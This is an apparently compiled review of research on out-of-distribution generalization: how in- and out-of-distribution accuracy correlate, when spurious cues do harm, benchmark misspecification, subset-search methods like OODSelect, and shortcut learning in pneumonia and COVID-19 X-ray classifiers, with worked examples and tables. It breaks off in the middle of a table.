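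Averaged over the ten tasks, the rank correlation between ID and OOD error was 0.49, well below what one would expect from the near-perfect fits on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Still, no other measurement on the ID data predicted OOD error better. Wenzel and colleagues did not find that more accurate networks overfit to spurious features at the expense of OOD accuracy, and they suggest that such trade-offs "may not be very common in non-adversarially chosen test sets."

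### Newer models

Some recent papers control for this correlation. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares language models on several OOD tests after removing the part of each score that ID performance predicts. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the images. Larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but in the DeiT3 family of vision transformers this was because their ID accuracy was higher. After controlling for ID accuracy, larger DeiT3 models tended to have slightly lower OOD accuracy (a partial correlation of −0.36).

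For models trained on huge collections of web data, it is often unclear whether a test set is OOD. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained versions of CLIP on web images that excluded the visual styles of the test sets. They found that much of CLIP's apparent OOD performance depends on having seen images in those styles. A web-trained model with high in-distribution and OOD accuracy may therefore have been tested under few new conditions, and its scores are weak evidence of how well it would perform if a cue stopped predicting the label.

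*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) tested ten methods for predicting a model's out-of-distribution performance without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. The methods mostly worked on synthetic corruptions such as blur and noise, but generally failed on natural shifts. This is a reason not to assume that performance is more predictable under natural shifts than under synthetic ones. It does not contradict accuracy on the line, since most of the methods rely on signals other than in-distribution accuracy, such as the model's confidence.

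### From a rising line to mild harm

The argument that spurious cues usually do little harm runs as follows:

1. If models got better ID scores by relying on cues that break, OOD accuracy would fall as ID accuracy rose.
2. On natural shifts, it rarely does.
3. Better ID scores therefore rarely come from such cues, and the harm from these cues is usually mild.

The first step does not hold when a cue is nearly perfect. On MNIST-CIFAR, every network that learned the digits scores about 100% on in-distribution data, whether or not it also learned the photographs. A plot of many such networks would show a vertical line, or a single point if they all ignored the photographs, so a search for falling lines would miss the most extreme form of simplicity bias.

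ID and OOD accuracy can also rise together when a cue certainly does harm. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues found that networks with higher ID accuracy mostly had higher worst-group accuracy too, even though misleading backgrounds caused many of the errors. A simple model shows how this happens. Let c be the strength of a network's core feature and s the weight it gives to a spurious cue. Suppose the network classifies a share Φ(c + s) of images correctly when the cue agrees with the label and Φ(c − s) when it conflicts. The cue agrees in 95% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data. The middle columns show networks with s = 1. The last column shows networks with the same c that ignore the cue (s = 0), so their accuracy is the same on both kinds of data.

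| Core strength c | ID accuracy with the cue | OOD accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95.3% | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 97.9% | 84.3% | 93.3% |
| 2.0 | 99.1% | 92.0% | 97.7% |

Among the networks that use the cue, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy because the core feature improves. Yet the cue lowers each network's OOD accuracy by 6 to 10 points. A plot of these networks alone could not show this loss, since they all rely on the cue equally, but adding networks that ignore the cue would show it. For example, the cue-free network with c = 1.5 has lower ID accuracy than any network that uses the cue, but higher OOD accuracy than all of them.

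The second step therefore depends on how varied the models are. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that even very different architectures can share biases, including simplicity bias, because they are trained in similar ways. They still found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy on several real datasets, most clearly when they trained classifiers to differ from one another. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels can help produce this inverse relation.

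The older methods that Miller and colleagues tested provide some evidence that simplicity bias is not the main cause of neural networks' lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. Nearest neighbors involves no gradient descent, but it followed the same line as the networks. If simplicity bias were the main cause, a method without gradient training would probably fall off that line. This evidence applies only to similar shifts, though. CIFAR-10.2 was meant to resemble CIFAR-10, so most cues that work on one should also work on the other.

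The direction of the line doesn't show how large the harm is, so it doesn't justify the word "mild" in the third step. In the study by Wenzel and colleagues, the architecture with the lowest average error misclassified 10.1% of ID images and 36.4% of OOD images, but this gap doesn't directly measure harm either. In the model above, the weakest network that uses the cue loses about 21 points between ID and OOD data, but ignoring the cue would raise its OOD accuracy by only 10. The other 11 points arise because the cue raised its ID accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide groups of examples for which the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy fails.

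The correlation supports a narrower claim, that among ordinarily trained models, choosing the one with the best ID accuracy seldom makes OOD accuracy worse. This is some evidence against the idea that progress on familiar data comes mainly from exploiting fragile cues. It provides little evidence about simplicity bias, because neither Miller and colleagues nor Wenzel and colleagues measured how complex the models' features were. A model that learns a simple, reliable cue and one that learns a complex core feature can both gain ID and OOD accuracy along the same trend line.

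## Whether natural benchmarks change the spurious cues at all

A rising line would also appear if the spurious cues still predicted the label in the test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou, Shiny Weng and Sanmi Koyejo argue that most leading benchmarks have this flaw. They call a benchmark misspecified when a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test data. If cows stand on grass in both datasets, a model that relies partly on grass does no worse than one that ignores it, and may do better.

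The group derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue. An earlier workshop paper by three of its four members, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words. In the OOD data, the correlation between cue and label must reverse, or the cue's signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. They report that ID and OOD accuracy no longer have a strong positive correlation where the correlation between cue and label reverses.

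### How far a cue has to weaken

An example with two features shows how far is far enough. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature has mean y and the cue has mean 1.5y in the training data, both with independent noise of variance 1. A linear classifier adds the core feature to w times the cue and answers with the sign of the sum. If the cue's mean is m·y in the test data, the classifier's accuracy is

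Φ( (1 + w·m) / √(1 + w²) )

where Φ again gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. The best weight for the training distribution is w = 1.5, which gives an ID accuracy of 96.4%. A classifier that uses only the core feature scores 84.1% on any test set.

If m falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the classifier that uses both features scores 91.7%, so the cue still helps. The two classifiers are equally accurate at m ≈ 0.535, where the cue alone would be right 70% of the time, down from 93% in training. Below that, the cue lowers accuracy even if it is still right more often than not, because the classifier still weights it as it did in training. If the cue reverses completely (m = −1.5), accuracy falls to 24.4%. The cue can also become harmful without a change in its mean. With m still at 1.5, this happens once the standard deviation of its noise rises from 1 to about 2.1.

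The table shows four classifiers that differ only in w.

| Weight on the cue | ID accuracy | OOD, m = 1.0 | OOD, m = 0.5 | OOD, m = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 91.0% | 86.8% | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | 96.1% | 92.1% | 85.6% | 36.2% |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 91.7% | 83.4% | 24.4% |

When the cue weakens a little, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy over almost the whole range. When the cue reverses, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, over the whole range. For shifts between these two, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and then falls.

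These classifiers all have an equally good core feature, but real models' core features vary in quality. As in the earlier model of networks that share a cue, a better core feature can raise both accuracies, even when the cue reverses completely. If w stays at 1.5 and the core feature's mean rises from 1 to 2, ID accuracy rises from 96.4% to 99.1% and OOD accuracy from 24.4% to 44.5%.

### The audit of existing benchmarks

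Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article based on interviews with two of the researchers, the audit covered several image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. The article also reports that the group applied its framework to the text dataset CivilComments and found that spurious correlations are a concern there too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, which Salaudeen also led, gives accuracy correlations of 0.89 on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita and 0.86 on a set of chest X-rays. Both test sets would be misspecified by the audit's standard.

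*OoD Bench* (2022) draws a distinction that plausibly explains why so many benchmarks would fail. In diversity shift, the test data contain new kinds of input, while in correlation shift, a feature's link to the label changes. Datasets such as PACS and VLCS, which group images by style or source, mostly produce diversity shift. For example, a network trained on photographs and tested on sketches has to handle an unfamiliar style, not a familiar cue that now indicates the wrong label. Colored MNIST is the exception in DomainBed because its third domain reverses the link between color and label. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), standard methods do poorly on that domain while remaining accurate on the other two.

 

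However, studies can reach different verdicts on the same dataset. On Terra Incognita, Wenzel and colleagues found low OOD accuracy or no clear relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, while the later study found a strong correlation across about 3,000 models. A cue that hurts every model about equally leaves such a correlation intact, so the correlation does not establish Salaudeen's claim to Stanford HAI that benchmarks with accuracy on the line "do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore".

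### Falling lines on real datasets

Teney and colleagues searched for inverse relations directly. Their main case is Camelyon17, the tumor-detection dataset with images from several hospitals, where nobody planted a cue. They took ten networks that the makers of the benchmark had trained from different random seeds, froze the features, and refitted the last layer of each in two ways:

- With ordinary training, they used ten new seeds and from one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.
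- With a method that makes classifiers differ, they trained 24 at a time under the same conditions, which gave 24,000.

The second method minimizes

classification loss + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

where h stands for an image's frozen features and ∇gᵢ(h) is the direction in which a change in those features would most increase classifier i's top score. The sum runs over all training images and all pairs of classifiers. Two classifiers that respond to the same features have similar directions and incur a large penalty, so training pushes them toward different features. The researchers set λ to 10 because it produced a wide range of ID accuracies.

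Among the ordinary classifiers built on one network, longer training usually went with lower OOD accuracy and slightly higher ID accuracy. The diversified classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies, which made the decline in OOD accuracy obvious. Across them, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so it peaked before ID accuracy did, much as in the table above when m is 0.5.

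Teney and colleagues then reproduced the result of earlier studies from their own data by keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The falling trends vanished, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Large differences in OOD accuracy between the networks hid the smaller trade-off within each one, and fixing the length of training removed most of that trade-off. Studies that keep only the models with the best ID accuracy also miss the trade-off. Teney and colleagues criticize *Spawrious* for this, because it tuned every method for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation.

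They also tested five other datasets without the diversifying method. They used ordinary training and several standard alternatives, such as balancing the classes, and recorded accuracy after every pass through the data.

| Dataset | What changes | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv, paper abstracts | Time period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Bird and background combinations | Clear trade-off |
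| CivilComments | Identity groups, scored on the worst | Trade-off with fine-tuning, minimal with frozen features |
| WildTime-Yearbook, school portraits | Time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission, hospital records | Time period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count inverse patterns on four of the five datasets. That is generous, because the Yearbook trade-off is small, the CivilComments pattern depends on the training method, and Waterbirds has a planted cue. The clear natural cases are Camelyon17 and the paper abstracts. These two show that inverse patterns do occur on real data, but Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of such patterns is difficult to estimate.

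The Waterbirds result also seems to contradict Izmailov and colleagues, who found that networks with higher ID accuracy mostly had higher worst-group accuracy. The results probably differ because the two groups varied different things. Izmailov and colleagues compared architectures and kinds of pretraining, which change how well a network represents the bird. Teney and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the training method and its length, which probably has more effect on how much weight the network gives the background.

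They explain the inverse pattern with a linear model that has reliable and spurious features. They prove that adding a spurious feature lowers the ID loss but raises the OOD loss if the feature's noise changes enough between the two distributions, even if the correlation does not reverse. They also suggest, informally, that the plot of OOD against ID accuracy changes with the size of the shift, from a rising line for mild shifts, through vertical and falling lines, to uniformly low OOD accuracy for extreme ones. They don't identify the features behind the trade-off on Camelyon17, so the result is evidence of harm from some pattern that does not transfer between hospitals, but that pattern may not be a simple one.

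### Noisy labels

Sanyal and colleagues found that wrong training labels can also reverse the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. They trained small networks on colored digits until the networks fitted every training label, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The test data had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

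They found the same on satellite images. They used a version of FMoW with an added correlation between region and label, applied label noise with a probability of 0.5, and tested on the original WILDS test set. Across more than 400 networks, the relation was inverse when the networks fitted all the noisy labels. It was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when early stopping or other limits prevented a perfect fit.

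Wrong labels have this effect because the core feature cannot explain them. To fit them, a network has to put weight on features that are irrelevant to the task, and a shift in those features then causes errors. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

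Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest score the classifier gives. Once k is large, Γ grows roughly in proportion to it. In a simulation with one useful feature among 300, larger training sets raised ID accuracy with or without label noise, but with noise they lowered OOD accuracy because they contained more wrong labels to memorize.

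This is weak evidence about natural benchmarks, since few carefully built datasets have close to 50% label noise. The runs without noise are more informative. The researchers strengthened a spurious cue in the training data and tested on data without that added correlation, yet ID and OOD accuracy still rose together in these runs. Either the cue did not weaken enough to do harm, or it did harm that was not visible in the trend between ID and OOD accuracy.

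### Representative and diagnostic tests

One reply to the misspecification argument is that a benchmark without reversals may be an accurate sample of the shifts that occur in practice, if those shifts seldom reverse a cue. Studies of tabular data about people give this some support. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt found in 2024 that models using all available features did better under benchmark shifts than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps, including one on income and one on voting. They found that many of the non-causal features had kept almost the same relation to the outcome, while several supposedly causal ones had changed the most.

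Machlanski and colleagues then simulated both situations. A model that used every feature outperformed the causal model when the non-causal features kept their effect, but did worse when that effect reversed. They add that a small shift may not cancel a spurious cue's advantage. So using every feature may usually help, as it does on these benchmarks, but the benchmarks may still be unable to show what happens when a cue fails.

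These are two different uses of a benchmark. A representative test samples the shifts that a model will meet, in proportion to how often they occur, and estimates its average accuracy. A diagnostic test breaks a particular cue to find out whether the model depends on it. In the two-feature example, suppose that every shift either lowers the cue's mean to 1.0 or reverses it to −1.5. The classifier that uses both features has the higher average accuracy as long as the share of reversals is below

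(91.7 − 84.1) / (91.7 − 24.4) ≈ 0.11

or about one shift in nine. A representative test would then correctly favor it. But the same test would be a bad way to rank methods for removing spurious cues. A method that removed the cue perfectly would score 84.1% on the common shift, against 91.7% for ordinary training, and would look like a failure. The poor showing of such methods on most of DomainBed is therefore compatible with their working as intended, although their results on Colored MNIST suggest that many of them do not.

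The choice of benchmark can decide which methods look best. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), datasets whose cues shift strongly, such as Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, favor methods that use group labels or compare statistics across environments, while subtle shifts like those in DomainBed can weaken the conditions these methods need. A reference model that cannot use the cue helps separate the error caused by the cue from other error. In the paper's experiment on colored digits, ordinary training with 500 images reached 69.0% OOD accuracy, and a network trained on gray digits reached 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%. Color therefore accounted for 13 of the 31 points of error with 500 images and 3 of the 10 with 2,000, and the rest would have remained without any spurious cue.

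Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritize benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is sensible for comparing robustness methods, but it would bias an estimate of typical harm because it selects test sets on which cues are likely to fail. Existing natural benchmarks are not a fair sample either. WILDS, for example, excludes shifts that caused little loss in performance. Salaudeen and colleagues also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a cue. Such data would show how badly models fail when a real cue stops being predictive, but estimating how often that happens would require a sample of deployments chosen without regard to the outcome.

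## Groups of test examples hidden by average accuracy

A test set can show a rising line even if better models do worse on most of its examples. Suppose that a model with higher ID accuracy gains 10 points over a weaker model on a quarter of the OOD data, and loses 2 points on the rest. Its average OOD accuracy changes by

0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = +1 point

A plot of average accuracy would show only the gain. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, an MIT paper with the same lead author as the audit of misspecified benchmarks, searched well-known benchmarks for losses hidden in this way.

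### How OODSelect works

The group's method, OODSelect, looks for the part of a test set where the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy fails:

1. Train many models on the ID data. The group trained between 710 and 4,200 per benchmark, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the training settings.
2. Measure each model's ID accuracy, and record which OOD examples it gets right.
3. Divide the models at random, with 60% for the search, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test.
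4. Fix a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which the search models' ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest correlation.
5. Use the validation models to choose the best version of the search, and report the correlation for the test models, which had no part in it.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. Step 4 therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

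corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy weighted by s) + λ · (S − Σ sⱼ)²

where the second term keeps the total weight close to S. This search can miss the best subset, so larger inverse subsets may exist than the ones it finds.

The group counts a relation as inverse if the correlation is −0.3 or lower. The table shows the largest subset with an inverse relation for each benchmark. The rank correlation in the last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models have little effect on it.

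| Benchmark | Correlation, all OOD data | Largest inverse subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
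| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The X-ray task is to classify images as normal or abnormal. Models train on four collections and are tested on a fifth. VLCS tests object recognition on photographs from a new collection, and PACS tests it on sketches.

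The group's main illustration is Terra Incognita, with test photographs from a wildlife camera in a new location. The correlation is 0.89 across all the test photographs but −0.77 on 1,000 selected by OODSelect. The selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out include centered bobcats in daylight, much like the training data.

The group reports that using rank correlations does not change its conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and CivilComments, but the correlation changes sign for PACS and hospital 5. For the 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs, the rank correlation is only −0.22, so a minority of unusual models probably produced much of the −0.77 correlation. Requiring both correlations to be −0.3 or lower shrinks the largest subset from 41% to 10% for hospital 5 and from 250 sketches to 20 for PACS. The subsets for the other benchmarks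 change little or not at all.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." This is too strong for the 75 percent figure. With a correlation of −0.46, a model two standard deviations above the mean in ID accuracy would on average be 0.92 standard deviations below the mean on the subset, and about 18% of models would do worse. The description fits a smaller set of 10,000 X-rays better, because the correlation there was −0.99, but that set is 14% of the test data.

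### Controls

Random subsets kept a positive correlation, and reasonably large ones showed a correlation about as strong as the full test set's. Choosing the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not reproduce the inverse relations either. When each family of architectures, such as ResNets, was used only in the search or only in the final test, the inverse relation on the X-rays weakened but did not disappear.

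Another control used the examples that models misclassified most often. The correlation on these was mostly near zero, so the group concludes that OODSelect does not simply pick out hard examples. But if nearly every model fails on an example, weak models cannot do much better on it than strong ones, so the hardest examples give a correlation near zero almost by construction. Models can differ more on larger sets of hard examples, and some of these sets did show a negative correlation. On the 2,500 hardest images from hospital 5, the correlation was −0.48 and the rank correlation −0.74.

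The group also tested vision-language models zero-shot, without training them on the benchmarks. On the chosen subsets, the models' accuracy rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The group warns against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the ID data and the chosen examples may be equally new to these models, or equally familiar if both were on the web.

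On VLCS and Terra Incognita, the better zero-shot models did better on the chosen examples. If most of those examples had wrong labels, better models should do worse on them however they were trained, so this result suggests that the inverse relation comes from something the other models learned from the ID data. The near-perfect correlations on the two medical datasets may mean less, because those tasks have only two classes and the score of a model close to chance can mostly reflect how often it gives each answer.

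### Choosing examples for the pattern they show

OODSelect picks examples because better models do worse on them, so this inverse relation is expected among the models used in the search. It also appeared in held-out models, which partly addresses the circularity. A search over thousands of examples could find some that the best search models got wrong by chance, but that pattern would not recur in other models. The inverse relation is therefore a stable property of these examples, at least for models trained in similar ways.

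However, the search and the final test use the same examples. A stricter test would define the subset by a rule, apply the rule to new patients or photographs, and check whether the inverse relation still holds. Without a rule, a hospital cannot tell whether its next X-ray belongs to the affected group.

The group tried to find what the chosen examples have in common, with weak results. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but a search for the most inverse examples would tend to pick the same ones even if they had nothing else in common. Language models' descriptions of the subsets included "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, whose test images are sketches, and "x-ray or radiographic" for the everyday photographs of VLCS. The group calls these descriptions inconsistent.

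Using medical records produced a more sensible description of the X-ray subset. Pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were more common in the subset than in the full test set (68% against 61%). The share of X-rays without any finding was almost the same (39% and 38%), so the subset is not just one of the two classes. But about a third of the subset has no pleural condition, so this category describes the whole subset poorly.

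Inverse examples also exist without distribution shift. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh et al., 2022) measured how a model's chance of classifying each image correctly changes as its overall accuracy rises. For many images in ordinary ID test sets, the chance falls over part of the range. One such image involves no spurious cue, but it is labeled only as a Dalmatian and also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate models detect the ball and become less confident in the Dalmatian label.

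Kaplun and colleagues then collected 1,000 inverse images from CINIC-10 into a dataset called CIFAR-10-Neg. As networks improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these images fell by about 20 points. Yet CINIC-10 as a whole gave one of the closest straight-line fits in the study by Miller and colleagues. Running the same search on held-out ID data would therefore be a useful control for OODSelect. Inverse examples would be evidence of harm from the shift only if the OOD data contained more of them than the held-out ID data did.

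Some inverse relations appear without any selection of examples. Teney and colleagues found one on Camelyon17 and point to published results with a clear inverse relation on three natural language inference benchmarks, all with severe shifts. Results on question answering, where the shifts were milder, showed a positive relation.

### From an inverse relation to a simple cue

Wrong labels could also explain why accuracy on some examples falls as models improve. In a two-class task, a model that identifies the true class with probability a is marked correct on a mislabeled example with probability 1 − a, so its score on such examples falls as it improves. Kaplun and colleagues used CLIP to filter out mislabeled images for this reason. The X-rays, CivilComments and Camelyon17, which have the largest inverse subsets by number of examples, are all two-class tasks. The X-ray collections also differ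 in their annotation guidelines, so a model that learns to follow the training collections' guidelines more closely could lose accuracy on borderline cases from the new hospital.

Even where a spurious cue is the cause, it may not be a simple one. Take the earlier model in which every network gives a cue the same weight (s = 1) and the networks differ only in the strength c of their core feature. On the examples where the cue conflicts with the label, accuracy is Φ(c − 1):

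| Core strength c | ID accuracy | Accuracy where the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 97.9% | 69.1% |
| 2.0 | 99.1% | 84.1% |

Both accuracies rise together, so OODSelect would miss exactly the examples on which the cue hurts accuracy. It finds examples that weaker models get right and stronger models get wrong, which suggests that the errors come from patterns the stronger models use more.

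If spurious cues do explain the subsets, many of them are probably fairly complex, because weaker models usually learn the simple ones too. The OODSelect paper notes that models can use features people cannot perceive, such as those that let an AI system predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Nobody has measured how hard the features behind these subsets are to learn, so OODSelect's results are weak evidence about simplicity bias in either direction.

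### Average harm and harm to a group

Even if a misleading cue explains one of the subsets, researchers could disagree about whether to call it spurious, because the models that use it do better on the test set as a whole.

On one view, a correlation that holds on average is not spurious. The MIT group links this view to Wenzel and colleagues, who saw no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on whole test sets. Wenzel and colleagues also warn that "conclusions from adversarially constructed test sets should not be generalized to broader settings." The subsets chosen by OODSelect are adversarially constructed, though Wenzel and colleagues say such sets can help document a particular model's weaknesses.

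The MIT group replies that harm to a subgroup is enough. It gives the example of the association between gender and occupation, which can bias a recommendation system. If the association is as common in the test data as in the training data, a model that relies on it will score well on average while serving some people badly.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show that this disagreement extends across the field. They reviewed 287 papers and sorted them by why the researchers objected to spurious correlations, with some papers in several categories. In 44%, researchers objected that the correlation fails to generalize, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Only 4% used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. Bell and Wang add that researchers who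 demand generalization rarely specify which data the correlation should generalize to, and that no correlation generalizes to every possible distribution.

The average definition makes a cue's status depend on the mix of examples. Suppose that a cue raises accuracy by 2 points for most patients and lowers it by 10 points for a share q of them. The average effect is

2(1 − q) − 10q

which is +0.8 points if q is 10% and −0.4 points if q is 20%. The cue would become spurious when the hospital's mix of patients changed, although its effect on each kind of patient had not.

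The subgroup definition is too broad if any set of examples counts as a group. Every imperfect cue misleads on the examples where it disagrees with the label, so every imperfect cue would then be spurious. The definition works only for groups that matter for some reason other than the model's mistakes, such as patients with a particular disease.

Under either definition, the harm depends on how large the group is and how much accuracy it loses. The OODSelect correlations don't measure that loss, since a correlation could be −0.99 even if accuracy fell by only a fraction of a percentage point between the weakest model and the best.

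## Failures from simple cues in medical images and wildlife photographs

Researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose at a new hospital or wildlife survey site, and in some cases they have identified a cue that contributed to the loss. These cues came from the way hospitals and biologists collect images, and nobody added them deliberately. The strongest match the label as closely as the digits do in MNIST-CIFAR.

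### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the 42,396 images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of the 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana. Knowing whether an image came from Mount Sinai or NIH removes about 32% of the uncertainty about pneumonia. By the same measure, the spurious cue removes 69% of the uncertainty about the label in Waterbirds and 14% in CelebA.

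A network trained to recognize which hospital an image came from was right on 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the token often reveals the hospital. But the network could identify the hospital without it, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% confidence.

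The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 for the network trained on both looks like serious harm, but much of it reflects an inflated starting score. Mount Sinai has 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data, and NIH has 79.9% of the other images. Ranking patients by hospital alone should therefore give an AUC of about

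(0.915 + 0.799) / 2 ≈ 0.857

and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images. Within a single hospital, where the cue is constant, the network trained on both did about as well as one trained only there. It also had the highest AUC in Indiana, although Indiana has only 39 cases of pneumonia and the differences are within the margin of error. The hospital cue made the network look better than it was, but there is no sign that it stopped the network from learning what pneumonia looks like.

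The group then varied the cue directly by drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
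| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Varying the imbalance is much like changing the correlation strength in a planted-cue dataset. Every imbalance raised the in-distribution score and lowered the Indiana score by 0.03 to 0.09. The margin of error on each Indiana score is about 0.09, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The hospital is probably the simpler feature, since networks recognize it almost perfectly and detect pneumonia only moderately well. But software extracted many of the pneumonia labels from written reports, and errors in those labels would also lower the pneumonia scores. Training at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient images from emergency ones without error, and the rate of pneumonia was 41.1% among the inpatient images and 32.8% among the emergency ones. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and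 one stored its images with inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

### COVID-19 and one source per class

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive images, gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the sources matches the label in every training image. Networks trained on this dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

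DeGrave and colleagues edited images to show what the networks relied on. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. These changes were far larger than those from swapping random patches. If the logarithm is natural, the first change multiplies the odds by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tend to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These are single examples, so they show that the networks used the cues but not how much each cue mattered on average.

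The drop in performance was at least as large for a logistic regression fitted to fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet. This suggests that the cue is simple enough for a linear rule to detect from general-purpose features. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so mild cases probably don't explain it.

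Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the cleanest comparison in *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning*. They used two datasets. QaTa-COV19 has 3,761 positive images from five sources and 3,761 negative images from seven others, while BIMCV has 2,461 of each from a single source. They trained networks on each dataset, both with the original images and with a box covering the lungs.

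In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) instead cropped the images to the area around the lungs and compared COVID-19 with other pneumonia. The table gives AUCs from both studies. In the first two rows, the OOD column shows each network's score on the other dataset.

| Study | Sources of the two classes | ID | ID, lungs covered | OOD |
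|---|---|---|---|---|
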